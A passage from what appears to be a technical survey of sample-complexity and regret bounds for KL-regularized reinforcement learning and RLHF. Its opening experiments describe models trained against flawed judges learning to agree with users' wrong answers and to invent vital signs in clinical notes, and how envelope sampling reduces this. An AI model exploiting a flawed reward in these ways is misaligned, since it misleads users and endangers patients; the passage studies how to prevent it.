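For long texts, the envelope can be almost the same as $\pi_j$, because if every response has a probability far below $e^{-S/\beta}$ under $\pi_j$, the formula multiplies all the probabilities by nearly the same factor. Dandapanthula and colleagues report that the reweighting matters when the judge overrates several bad responses by different amounts.

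They also analyse a simple model with $K$ overrated bad responses, which together have probability $\epsilon$ under the reference. Each label corrects only the response it belongs to. Removing the errors takes on the order of $(K/\epsilon)\log K$ labels when sampling from the reference, but only on the order of $K\log K$ when sampling from the envelope. No other sampling distribution improves on that order.

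Dandapanthula and colleagues found results consistent with this prediction in a controlled test on trivia questions. A user stated a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded the model for agreeing. The model could choose only between the correct answer and the user's, so the researchers could compute the regularized optimum exactly.

| Policy | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 3.1% |
| Optimum for the uncorrected judge | 37.7% |
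| After 256 labels on the model's own answers | over 33% |
| After 256 labels on envelope samples | 2.1% |

Collecting labels for all 116 possible answers took about 450 envelope draws, compared with more than 14,000 draws from the model.

The second experiment trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to write clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. The judge rewarded complete notes and so overrated those with invented vital signs. Another language model rewrote the judge's scoring rules using eight labelled notes. When those notes came from the original model, training raised the share of notes with at least three invented vital signs from 1.6% to 19.8%. With notes from the envelope, that share fell to 1.0%.

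Overall quality started at 0.651, fell to 0.563 in the first case and rose to 0.658 in the second. Envelope sampling prevented a large loss but produced little gain. A language model supplied the labels that would normally come from physicians, so the test doesn't measure how well eight expert labels would work.

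## Fewer samples for the regularized goal (2023–2026)

With a KL penalty, a learner needs on the order of $1/(\beta\epsilon)$ samples to bring the regularized gap below $\epsilon$, instead of the usual $1/\epsilon^2$, as long as $\epsilon$ is smaller than $\beta$. Most analyses before 2023 did not show this reduction because they did not account for the penalty's statistical benefit. In the worst case, the reduction disappears when the goal is plain expected reward.

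### Why small reward errors cost little

Suppose a learner estimates the reward as $\hat r=r^*+f$, where $f$ is the error, and uses the regularized optimum $\hat\pi$ for $\hat r$. The formula for the optimum makes $\hat\pi$ proportional to $\pi^*e^{f/\beta}$. For one prompt, the gap identity then gives

$$J_\beta(\pi^*)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)=\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[f]-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[e^{f/\beta}\big].$$

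If $f$ is small compared with beta, the first term on the right is about $\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[f]+\mathrm{Var}_{\pi^*}(f)/\beta$, and the second is about $\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[f]+\mathrm{Var}_{\pi^*}(f)/(2\beta)$. Subtracting them leaves

$$J_\beta(\pi^*)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)\approx\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi^*}(f)}{2\beta}.$$

The loss is quadratic in the error because the penalized objective is curved at its maximum, so a slightly wrong policy loses very little. An error that is the same for every response has no variance and causes no loss. Liu proves a version without the approximation. If the errors on different responses differ by at most $\beta$, the loss is at most $\tfrac34\mathrm{Var}_{\hat\pi}(f)/\beta$. If they differ by more, the loss is at most the largest error minus the smallest, which is the ordinary linear bound.

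An example with two equally likely answers illustrates both cases. Suppose one answer's reward is higher by $\Delta$, but the data don't show which. The best hedge is to give each answer half the time, which leaves a regularized gap of $\beta\log\cosh(\Delta/2\beta)$. Liu also uses this quantity to prove lower bounds.

| Reward difference | Regularized gap at beta = 0.1 | Loss without a penalty |
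|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0005 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.043 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.5 |

From $n$ samples, a learner can typically estimate a reward to within about $1/\sqrt n$. Ignoring constants and coverage, the gap is therefore of order

$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{\sqrt n},\;\frac{1}{\beta n}\right\},\qquad\text{so a gap of }\epsilon\text{ takes about}\qquad n\approx\frac{1}{\epsilon\max\{\epsilon,\beta\}}.$$

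With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the formula $1/(\beta\epsilon)$ gives 1,000 samples, compared with 10,000 for $1/\epsilon^2$. When $\epsilon = 0.1$, both formulas give 100.

### From exploration to human feedback

Lan's 2021 analysis of mirror descent contained a bound of order $1/(\beta\epsilon)$, but for a learner that can sample from any state. Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration*, proved such a rate for a learner that must explore an unknown environment. Their environment has $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode. Their main problem has no rewards, and the learner tries to make its whole path as unpredictable as possible.

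Tiapkin and colleagues' algorithm first learns a policy that explores well and uses it to collect independent episodes. It then estimates the environment's transition probabilities from these episodes and solves the entropy-regularized problem for the estimated environment. It needs on the order of $H^8S^4A/\epsilon$ episodes, while a simpler algorithm in the same paper needs about $H^3SA/\epsilon^2$. With 10 states and 10 steps, the first bound is smaller only when $\epsilon$ is below $10^{-8}$, ignoring constants. The result therefore showed that a fast rate of $1/\epsilon$ was possible, but did not give a useful number of samples. They also adapted the method to ordinary rewards with an entropy bonus, where the number of episodes is a polynomial in $S$, $A$ and $H$ divided by $\beta\epsilon$.

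In 2024, Zhao and colleagues proved the fast rate for contextual bandits and RLHF. They bound the gap by

$$\frac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\gamma}\big[f(x,y)^2\big],$$

where $\pi_\gamma$ is the regularized optimum for some reward between the estimate and the truth. The learner doesn't know this policy and can't sample from it, so a small error on the reference's responses isn't enough by itself.

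Their method solves this by collecting ratings in two batches. The learner first collects about $D^2/\beta^2$ ratings of responses from the reference policy, where $D^2$ is the error-based all-policy concentrability. These bring the reward error below $\beta$ on every response. The learner then computes the regularized optimum for this rough reward estimate and collects about $1/(\beta\epsilon)$ ratings of responses from it. Because the rough estimate is accurate to within $\beta$, no response is more than $e^4\approx55$ times as likely under $\pi_\gamma$ as under the policy that produced the second batch. A reward model refitted to all the ratings is therefore accurate enough on the responses that $\pi_\gamma$ is likely to produce.

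Up to the factor $\log N$ for the size of the reward class, the total is

$$\frac{D^2}{\beta^2}+\frac{1}{\beta\epsilon}.$$

For $D^2=100$, $\beta=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.001$, this comes to 20,000, compared with 1,000,000 for the corresponding bound when only the reference's responses are rated, $D^2/(\beta\epsilon)$. A single fresh batch of labels can therefore greatly reduce the number of ratings needed, even without an exploration bonus. But poor coverage still requires many ratings when the penalty is weak. At $\beta=0.01$, the first batch alone needs a million.

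The method also works with comparisons instead of ratings, but both batches then grow by a factor of $e^B$, where $B$ is the largest possible reward. If KL-ball coverage $C$ replaces all-policy concentrability, the bound becomes $C/(\beta\epsilon)$ up to other factors. Coverage then multiplies the number of samples again, and Zhao and colleagues leave open whether it could be an added term instead under that condition.

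They also prove that some problems require at least on the order of

$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{\beta\epsilon},\;\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\right\}\log N$$

samples, even if the learner chooses its responses as it goes. For small $\epsilon$ this matches the upper bound in its dependence on beta and $\epsilon$, so curvature can't produce a faster rate than $1/(\beta\epsilon)$ in general.

### What a fixed dataset must cover

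A learner with a fixed dataset can't collect the second batch, but Zhao and colleagues show in a 2025 paper on offline learning that pessimism can replace it. Their algorithm fits a reward function by least squares to rated responses from the reference policy, subtracts an uncertainty term from each response's estimated reward, and returns the policy that maximizes the KL-regularized objective with these lowered rewards.

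The proof uses the fact that a pessimistic estimate is never too high, so its error $f$ is zero or negative everywhere. Let $\pi_\gamma$ be proportional to $\pi^*e^{\gamma f/\beta}$, which moves from the optimal policy at $\gamma=0$ to the learned one at $\gamma=1$. For one prompt, the average squared error changes along this path at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\gamma}[f^2]=\frac1\beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\gamma}[f^3]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\gamma}[f^2]\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\gamma}[f]\Big)\le0.$$

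The inequality holds because moving along the path takes probability away from the responses with the largest errors. The average squared error along the path is therefore highest under the optimal policy, and the gap is at most $\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[f^2]/\beta$. This bound does not depend on an unknown intermediate policy. Without pessimism, a response whose reward is overestimated could gain probability along the path and increase the average error.

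The resulting sample complexity is of order $D_*^2\log N/(\beta\epsilon)$, where $D_*^2$ is the error-based single-policy concentrability. In the earlier four-answer example, all-policy concentrability was 100 and single-policy concentrability was 5.8, so using the single-policy version makes the bound about 17 times smaller.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound, of order

$$C_*\min\left\{\frac{1}{\beta\epsilon},\;\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\right\}\log N,$$

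where $C_*$ is single-policy concentrability in its probability-ratio form. Coverage must therefore multiply the cost of offline learning in the worst case. The two bounds use different versions of concentrability, and neither version bounds the other up to a constant, so they don't match exactly.

### Penalties that need no coverage condition

The same paper also studies f-divergence penalties in which $f$ is strongly convex (its second derivative is at least some $\alpha>0$), such as chi-squared, where $\alpha=1$. With these penalties, a learner that fits the reward and optimizes it without pessimism needs only about $\log N/(\alpha\beta\epsilon)$ samples. Surprisingly, this bound has no coverage coefficient, and a lower bound matches its order.

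The curvature of the penalty again explains the difference. With a KL penalty, a squared reward error is weighted in proportion to the response's probability under a policy near the optimum. With a strongly convex penalty, the weight is at most proportional to the response's probability under the reference policy, divided by $\alpha\beta$. The data come from the reference policy, so they measure the error with this same weighting.

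This doesn't mean that a chi-squared penalty lets a learner find rare good answers with little data. If the reference policy gives an excellent answer once in a million responses, the chi-squared optimum at beta = 0.1 gives it at most 11 times in a million (for rewards between 0 and 1), so missing that answer barely lowers the learner's regularized objective. The penalty itself keeps the optimum well covered by the reference. When Huang and colleagues used a chi-squared penalty but measured plain expected reward, their guarantee still required coverage of the comparison policy.

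Simulations by Zhao and colleagues agree with the theory. On two-answer problems taken from the lower-bound proofs, the gap, averaged over 100 runs, fell roughly as $1/n$ for both penalties. On problems with linear rewards, changing the reference's coverage consistently shifted the KL-regularized gap but had little effect on the chi-squared gap when there were many samples. They also tested images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, using a uniform reference and one that strongly favoured a single label. Under KL, the choice of reference mattered for small samples, but its effect faded as the data grew. The lower bound describes the hardest problems, so ordinary datasets can be easier.

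### Optimal rates for offline bandits

Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, settle the simplest offline case up to logarithmic factors. They consider $S$ prompts with $A$ possible responses each, and a separate reward for every pair. Their learner lowers each average rating by an amount that shrinks like one over the square root of the number of ratings. It needs on the order of

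$$\frac{SA\,C_*}{\epsilon\max\{\epsilon,\beta\}}$$

samples, and no method can do substantially better at any strength of the penalty, provided that the dataset is large enough and beta small enough relative to $S$, $A$ and $C_*$. The earlier bound of Zhao and colleagues is larger by a factor of $SA$ here, because its uncertainty term has to allow for errors across the whole reward class at once.

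Offline learning of plain reward needs about $SC/\epsilon^2$ samples, without the factor $A$, where $C$ is the coverage of a deterministic best policy. The extra factor does not always mean that regularized learning needs many more samples, because $C_*$ can be much smaller than $C$ when several responses tie for best. Suppose the reference is uniform over 300 responses, 100 of which tie for best. As the penalty vanishes, the regularized optimum spreads evenly over those 100, so $C_*$ is 3. A policy that always gives one of them has a coverage of 300. Then $AC_*$ is 900, which is only a constant factor larger than $C$. Ji and colleagues use ties of this kind to prove their lower bound for weak penalties.

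Pessimism affects the constants more than the rate. For preference data, Ji and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Wu and colleagues that doesn't require pessimism but has an extra factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, or about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. The factor $A$ is a bigger obstacle for language models. Learning a separate reward for each of $10^{470}$ responses is impossible, so any practical guarantee must rely on a reward class that generalizes between responses.

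### Forward KL

Forward KL is convex but not strongly convex in the sense above, so the result without a coverage condition doesn't cover it. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, study the objective with the penalty $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. Its optimum is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\lambda(x)-r(x,y)},$$

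where $\lambda(x)$ is larger than every reward for the prompt and makes the probabilities sum to 1.

A pessimistic reward estimate gives a sample complexity of order $SA\,C_*^2/(\beta\epsilon)$ for separate rewards and $C_*D_*^2\log N/(\beta\epsilon)$ for a general reward class. The lower bound is $SA/(\beta\epsilon)$, so the rate in $\epsilon$ is optimal, but the best dependence on coverage remains unknown. The slow rate returns when the penalty is weak, as it also does with reverse KL.

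That dependence can be severe because forward KL mainly penalizes a policy for abandoning the reference's usual responses and does little to keep it away from rare ones. Suppose an answer with reward 1 has a reference probability of one in a million, and all other answers have reward 0. At beta = 0.1, the reverse-KL optimum gives that answer 2.2% of the time and the forward-KL optimum gives it 90% of the time. The 90% would hardly change if the answer were even rarer under the reference. In this example, $C_*$ is 900,000 and its square is about $8\times10^{11}$.

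### Problems with several decisions

When a policy makes a sequence of decisions in a random environment, the learner also has to estimate what each action leads to. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, 2026) studies Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of every state–action pair and updates the estimate after each observed step. The paper replaces the usual maximum over actions with the soft value. With a pessimistic correction, the method's bound is about $H^7SA\,C_*/(\beta\epsilon)$ recorded episodes. Without pessimism, the rate is still $1/\epsilon$, but the bound grows by a factor of $He^{H(H+1)/\beta}$. For five steps at beta = 0.1, the exponential alone is about $10^{130}$. Hao and colleagues conclude that a fast rate doesn't require pessimism, which is true of the exponent, but only the pessimistic bound could be small enough to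 be useful.

Liu finds the optimal dependence on the horizon in an easier setting. The rewards are known, and the learner can request a random next state for any of $K$ state–action pairs. Future rewards are discounted by $\gamma$, and $H=1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps that matter. The learner draws equally many next states for every pair, builds an estimated environment and computes its regularized optimum. Up to logarithmic factors, this requires

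$$\frac{KH^3}{\epsilon\max\{\epsilon,\beta\}}$$

samples, plus a smaller term of order $KH$. No algorithm can do better when $\epsilon$ is below the order of $\min\{H,H^2/\beta\}$, even if it chooses each sample after seeing the previous ones.

The best earlier fast bound was $KH^5/(\beta\epsilon)$. For $H=10$ and $\beta=0.1$, that bound beats the slow rate of $KH^3/\epsilon^2$ only when $\epsilon$ is below 0.001, while Liu's bound beats it whenever $\epsilon$ is below 0.1. A direct argument squares the largest possible value error at every step and sums the results, which gives $H^4$. Liu removes one factor of $H$ by showing that these errors can't all be large at once, because the error at one state is partly an average of the errors at the states that follow.

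In simulations of a small environment with $H=40$ and four values of $\beta$, the worst-case gap fell like $1/\sqrt N$ until the number of samples per pair, $N$, reached about $H^3/\beta^2$, and then like $1/N$. For $N$ between 100 and 30 million, the gap stayed within a factor of 3.6 of the predicted $\min\{\sqrt{H^3/N},\,H^3/(\beta N)\}$. Most of these sample sizes are smaller than the theorem requires, so the rate seems to hold more widely than the proof guarantees.

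Liu also derives the exact limit of $N$ times the expected gap. This limit has the same form as $\mathrm{Var}(f)/(2\beta)$, but it replaces the reward error's variance with the variance of the estimated long-run values and weights each state by how often the optimal policy visits it. On seven test problems with a million samples per pair, measured gaps agreed with this formula to within 2.1%. Sampling some pairs more often, in proportions derived from the theory, reduced the gap by a factor of up to 2.57. These proportions depend on the unknown environment, so a learner would have to estimate them.

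The factor $H^3$ comes from environments in which a policy returns to the same uncertain state many times. When Liu replaced the loops in the test environment with chains of distinct states, the constant grew roughly like $H^2$. A model that only writes text never returns to an earlier state and has only the reward to learn, and the bandit bounds describe how many samples that takes. Liu's rate is more relevant to a model whose tools return unpredictable results.

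### The bounds in common notation

The table omits constants and all logarithmic factors except $\log N$. $D^2$ is the error-based all-policy concentrability, and $D_*^2$ is the single-policy version. $C_*$ is the largest probability ratio between the optimal policy and the policy that collected the data. In problems with several steps, this ratio compares how often the two policies reach each state–action pair.

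| Source | Setting and assumptions | Sufficient samples | Necessary samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiapkin and colleagues, 2023 | Exploration over several steps, entropy bonus | $\mathrm{poly}(S,A,H)/(\beta\epsilon)$ | – |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | Bandit with two batches of ratings, all-policy coverage | $\big(D^2/\beta^2+1/(\beta\epsilon)\big)\log N$ | $\min\{1/(\beta\epsilon),1/\epsilon^2\}\log N$ |
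| Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | Offline bandit, pessimism, single-policy coverage | $D_*^2\log N/(\beta\epsilon)$ | $C_*\min\{1/(\beta\epsilon),1/\epsilon^2\}\log N$ |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | Offline bandit, strongly convex penalty, no coverage condition | $\log N/(\alpha\beta\epsilon)$ | $\log N/(\alpha\beta\epsilon)$ |
| Ji and colleagues, 2026 | Offline bandit, pessimism, separate rewards | $SA\,C_*/(\epsilon\max\{\epsilon,\beta\})$ | Same order |
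| Zhao and colleagues, 2026 | Offline bandit, forward KL, pessimism, separate rewards | $SA\,C_*^2/(\beta\epsilon)$ | $SA/(\beta\epsilon)$ |
| Hao and colleagues, 2026 | Offline, several steps, pessimism | $H^7SA\,C_*/(\beta\epsilon)$ | – |
| Liu, 2026 | Several steps, known rewards, samples from any state–action pair | $KH^3/(\epsilon\max\{\epsilon,\beta\})$ | Same order |

Bounds written with $1/(\beta\epsilon)$ alone apply when $\epsilon$ is small enough relative to $\beta$. The forward-KL and strongly convex rows are for gaps in different objectives, so a smaller number there doesn't mean a better policy.

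### A faster rate for a different goal

The main objection to these results is that they change the goal. Converting a bound on the regularized gap into one on the gap in plain expected reward adds at most $\beta\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the reference's probability of giving a best response. Keeping this term no larger than $\epsilon$ requires $\beta \le \epsilon/\log(1/p)$, which is about 0.002 when $p=0.01$ and $\epsilon=0.01$. $\beta$ is then smaller than $\epsilon$, and the learner again needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ samples.

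Liu makes the same point for a sequence of decisions. With a uniform reference over $A$ actions, the regularized optimum is within $\beta H\log A$ of the unregularized one. Approximating the unregularized optimum to accuracy $\epsilon$ therefore requires $\beta$ of about $\epsilon/(H\log A)$, which brings back the slow rate, $KH^3/\epsilon^2$. So a KL penalty doesn't reduce the worst-case number of samples needed to maximize reward. Tiapkin and colleagues describe regularization as a way to trade bias for sample complexity, which fits all the results in the table.

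At the other extreme, a strong penalty makes the regularized problem easy because the reference model is already close to optimal. For rewards between 0 and 1, its regularized gap is at most $1/(8\beta)$. At $\beta = 12.5$, the gap is at most 0.01, so the learner needs no data to reach that accuracy.

Beta doesn't always have to be as small as $\epsilon$. In the earlier example with a poor, a fair and a good answer, the regularized optimum's expected reward is 0.032 below the maximum at beta = 0.1 but only 0.0002 below it at beta = 0.05. The bias shrinks this quickly because the good answer's reward is 0.5 higher than the next best. But a gap that large also makes the task easy for a learner without a penalty, which only has to identify the best answer and doesn't need precise reward estimates, so the penalty still gives no clear advantage for plain reward.

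The fast rate is useful if developers want to maximize the regularized objective itself, as Xiong and colleagues argue they do when a model must stay varied and faithful to its earlier training. Developers then have to choose beta to preserve those qualities and accept the sample size that results. At beta = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the fast rate begins only after about a million samples, before multiplying by the size of the reward class and the coverage coefficient.

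## Regret online, with and without exploration bonuses (2025–2026)

An online learner's regret is the sum of the regularized gaps of all the policies it uses, including the poor early ones. Worst-case regret over $T$ rounds grows like $\sqrt T$ without a KL penalty, but can grow like $\log T$ with a fixed one. A learner can reach the $\log T$ rate with an exploration bonus or by sampling from whichever policy currently looks best, though the guarantee for sampling without a bonus is exponentially worse when the penalty is weak.

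### From squared errors to logarithmic regret

Without a penalty, the gap in round $t$ is typically about $1/\sqrt t$. A KL penalty makes the loss quadratic in the reward error, so the gap falls to about $1/(\beta t)$ once $t$ exceeds $1/\beta^2$. The sum $1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1T$ is about $\log T$, so the regret is logarithmic. At $\beta = 0.1$, ignoring constants, the total regret is about 65 after 10,000 rounds and 111 after a million, compared with 199 and 1,999 without a penalty.

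### KL-UCB

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first logarithmic bound for contextual bandits with this objective. Their algorithm, KL-UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), repeats four steps:

1. Fit a reward function $\hat r_t$ to all past ratings by least squares.
2. Add a bonus $b_t(x,y)$ that is large where the data leave the reward uncertain.
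3. Multiply the reference probabilities by $e^{(\hat r_t+b_t)/\beta}$ and rescale them to sum to 1.
4. Sample a response to the next prompt from this policy and get a rating.

The bonus is proportional to

$$U_t(x,y)=\max_{r_1,r_2}\frac{|r_1(x,y)-r_2(x,y)|}{\sqrt{\lambda+\sum_{i\le t}\big(r_1(x_i,y_i)-r_2(x_i,y_i)\big)^2}},$$

with a cap at 1. The maximum runs over reward functions that still fit the data, and $\lambda$ is a small constant. A response gets a large bonus if two such functions agree on the past responses but disagree on this one.

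With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret is at most of order

$$\frac{d_E}{\beta}\,\log\frac{NT}{\delta},$$

where $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions. The eluder dimension $d_E$ is the largest total that $\min\{1,U_t^2\}$ can reach over $T$ rounds, a measure of how often new responses can surprise the learner. For rewards linear in $d$ features, it is of order $d\log T$. The theorem requires no coverage condition on the reference. It does assume that the candidates include the true reward, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the learner sees noisy ratings instead of comparisons.

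Earlier analyses of optimistic methods discarded the KL terms, which left a sum of bonuses that grows like $\sqrt T$. Zhao and colleagues keep those terms and get a sum of squared bonuses. Their argument mirrors the one for pessimism with a fixed dataset. If $\hat r_t+b_t$ is never below the true reward, the average squared error rises along the path from the optimal policy to the learned one, so it is highest under the learned policy. The learner samples from that policy, so it collects data that help correct large errors.

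Zhao and colleagues relate their result to the modest amount of data needed to fine-tune language models. They cite models with 52 billion and 671 billion parameters that improved substantially with tens of thousands of samples or thousands of training steps. But these models were already capable before fine-tuning, so their efficiency is weak evidence about the KL penalty.

### Strong and weak penalties

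The general bound is loose in the simplest case, a single prompt with $K$ responses and a separate reward for each. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) improves it from $K^2\log^2T/\beta$ to $K\log^2T/\beta$, up to other logarithmic factors. Its version of KL-UCB gives a response sampled $n$ times the bonus $\sqrt{2\log(TK/\delta)/n}$. The squared bonus shrinks like $1/n$, so each response contributes about $\log T$ to the sum of squared bonuses, and the confidence level contributes another logarithm. A standard concentration inequality would add a term of order $\sqrt T$, which Ji and colleagues avoid by bounding the variance more carefully.

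They also prove that no algorithm can have worst-case regret below the order of

$$\frac K\beta\,\log\frac{\beta^2T}{K}.$$

In the hard problems, the reference is uniform and half the responses have rewards of $1/2\pm\Delta$, where $\Delta=\sqrt{K/t}$. After $t$ rounds, the learner has sampled a typical response about $t/K$ times, too few to tell which side of 1/2 its reward is on. Each mistake adds about $\Delta^2/(\beta K)$ to the loss per round, and the learner makes on the order of $K$ mistakes. The loss per round is therefore about $K/(\beta t)$, so the total loss again grows logarithmically with the number of rounds.

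Both logarithmic bounds apply when $1/\beta\le\sqrt{T/K}$. For weaker penalties, regret is of order $\sqrt{KT}$ up to logarithmic factors, as in an ordinary bandit. With $T=10{,}000$ rounds and $K=100$ responses, the threshold is $\beta=0.1$, where $K/\beta$ and $\sqrt{KT}$ both equal 1,000. For a fixed $\beta$, the logarithmic bounds start to apply after about $K/\beta^2$ rounds, which is a million rounds for 100 responses at $\beta=0.01$.

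Ji and colleagues simulated choosing among four responses for a million rounds and recorded the highest regret across many reward gaps. Regret grew like $\sqrt T$ without a KL penalty. With one, its growth slowed over time, and this happened sooner when the penalty was stronger. For their weakest penalty, $\beta = 0.002$, the predicted switch from $\sqrt T$ to slower growth comes only at the end of the run.

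The extra logarithm in the upper bound matters at realistic sizes. With 100 responses and beta = 0.1, $K\log^2T/\beta$ falls below $\sqrt{KT\log T}$ only after nearly 60 million rounds, ignoring constants. Ji and colleagues suspect that this logarithm comes from requiring the bound to hold with high probability, and they leave open whether a bound on average regret could avoid it.

### Sampling without a bonus

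The exploration bonus is difficult to compute for models as complex as neural networks. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that a learner can achieve logarithmic regret without it. Their greedy learner uses the regularized optimum for its current reward estimate, as if that estimate were correct.

In an ordinary bandit, a greedy learner can fail permanently. If the best response gets an unlucky first rating, the learner may never try it again. A KL penalty prevents this because, for rewards between 0 and 1, every regularized optimum satisfies

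$$e^{-1/\beta}\le\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le e^{1/\beta}.$$

The learner therefore keeps trying every response that the reference gives, and its data always cover the other candidate policies to some extent.

In each round, the algorithm compares a response from the current policy with one from the reference, then refits by maximum likelihood. Wu and colleagues prove logarithmic regret for the Bradley–Terry model and for general preferences, which allow cycles. In the general case, they replace the reward with a game between two policies, each penalized for diverging from the reference. At equilibrium, both players use the same policy, with probabilities proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{P(y)/\beta}$, where $P(y)$ is the probability that $y$ beats a response from that policy. The same limits on the probability ratio therefore apply. Earlier work on this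 game had implied regret of order $\sqrt T$.

The regret in these theorems counts only the current policy's response. The reference policy's responses do not improve over time, so if users see both, their total loss still grows in proportion to $T$.

### The price of greed

Wu and colleagues focus mainly on how regret grows with $T$, and in their theorems, dropping the bonus multiplies the regret bound by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. Ji and colleagues report the bound with a factor of $e^{2/\beta}/\beta$, compared with $1/\beta$ for KL-UCB.

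| Beta | $e^{1/\beta}$ | $e^{2/\beta}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 55 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 485 million |
| 0.05 | 485 million | $2.4\times10^{17}$ |

Wu and colleagues leave open whether an exponential factor is necessary. Some such factor seems unavoidable for a learner that finds good responses only by chance. The regularized optimum can give a response half the time only if the reference gives it with probability at least $\frac12e^{-1/\beta}$, and finding such a response by sampling from the reference can take about $2e^{1/\beta}$ draws. In the earlier example of a good response that the reference gives once in a million draws, a greedy learner that treats untested responses as equally good will probably still match the reference after 100,000 rounds, with a regret of 31,000 at $\beta = 0.05$.

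The simulations in the 2025 paper used six responses and beta = 1. Greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than methods with a bonus, but its regret grew similarly. With beta = 1 and rewards between 0 and 1, no response can fall below 37% of its reference probability, so the simulations don't test greedy sampling where exploration is hard.

Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, remove the eluder dimension from the greedy bound. With ratings, regret is at most of order

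$$\frac{e^{2/\beta}}{\beta}\,\log T\,\log\frac{NT}{\delta},$$

and they extend the result to both kinds of preference data. In their proof, any two regularized optima differ by a factor of at most $e^{2/\beta}$ in the probability of any response. Data from all earlier policies therefore bring the average squared error under any such policy down to about $e^{2/\beta}/t$, however complicated the reward class is, apart from its size $N$.

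Wang and colleagues conclude that greedy sampling has a better guarantee than sampling with a bonus under a strong penalty, but a worse one under a weak penalty. The greedy bound is smaller than the general KL-UCB bound when $e^{2/\beta}\log T$ is below $d_E$. For linear rewards, $d_E$ is of order $d\log T$, so the number of features $d$ must exceed about 7 at $\beta = 1$ and about 485 million at $\beta = 0.1$, ignoring constants.

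However, this compares two upper bounds, at least one of which is loose. For $K$ separate rewards, $\log N$ is of order $K\log T$, so the greedy bound becomes $e^{2/\beta}K\log^2T/\beta$. The sharper KL-UCB bound of Ji and colleagues is smaller by a factor of $e^{2/\beta}$ at every $\beta$ where it applies. The apparent advantage of greedy sampling may therefore come from how theorists analysed KL-UCB for general reward classes, and no one has proved that a bonus does harm under a strong penalty.

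### Other divergences

*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) extends KL-UCB to other f-divergence penalties and to comparisons. Each round compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, so both policies improve as learning proceeds. Regret is still logarithmic, but the bound gains a factor that depends on the penalty. This factor is the largest value of $1/(z f''(z))$, where $z=\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, over the regularized optimal policies for the reward functions under consideration.

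| Penalty | $1/(z f''(z))$ | Factor in the bound |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 1 | 1 |
| KL plus $(z-1)^2$ | $1/(1+2z)$ | Below 1 |
| Forward KL | $z$ | Largest probability ratio |

Wu and colleagues note that the forward-KL factor is at least 1, but it can be much larger. It is 900,000 in the earlier example where the forward-KL optimum gives a one-in-a-million answer 90% of the time.

They also propose a method without a bonus. It samples responses in proportion to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/f''(z)$, which measures how strongly an error in the estimated reward would change the policy. With a KL penalty, this distribution is the current policy, which helps explain why greedy sampling explores reasonably well. With the mixed penalty in the table, it is flatter, and a response whose probability has risen tenfold gets only 1.4 times the weight, relative to the reference, of one whose probability hasn't changed.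 In some rounds, the method instead compares a response that looks good with one that looks bad, in case the current estimates are badly wrong. The gap of its final policy shrinks like $1/T$, but this guarantee holds only in the limit of many samples and doesn't bound regret.

In simulations with ten responses and 25-dimensional rewards, this method did better than the bonus, and greedy sampling was competitive. Wu and colleagues also report smaller gaps under the mixed penalty than under KL. But the gaps are measured on different objectives, and the mixed penalty is stronger at the same beta, so the comparison doesn't show that the mixed penalty produces better responses.

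### Counting only the top response

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, argues that regularized regret makes greedy learning look slower than it is, because the learner must get the whole distribution right. Kang instead measures temperature-zero regret, the reward lost by always giving the response that the current reward model ranks highest. Under this measure, the total regret of greedy learning stays bounded however long it runs. With a fixed dataset sampled from the reference, the expected loss shrinks exponentially with the number of comparisons, so reaching a loss of $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $\log(1/\epsilon)$ comparisons instead of $1/\epsilon$.

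The main assumption is that, under every reward function in the class, one response beats all others by at least a fixed margin. Once the reward error is small compared with this margin, the top choice is correct and the loss is exactly zero. Kang defends the margin by arguing that people can't reliably distinguish very small differences in quality. For text, this seems to count against the assumption, because a good answer usually has many paraphrases that people would rate the same.

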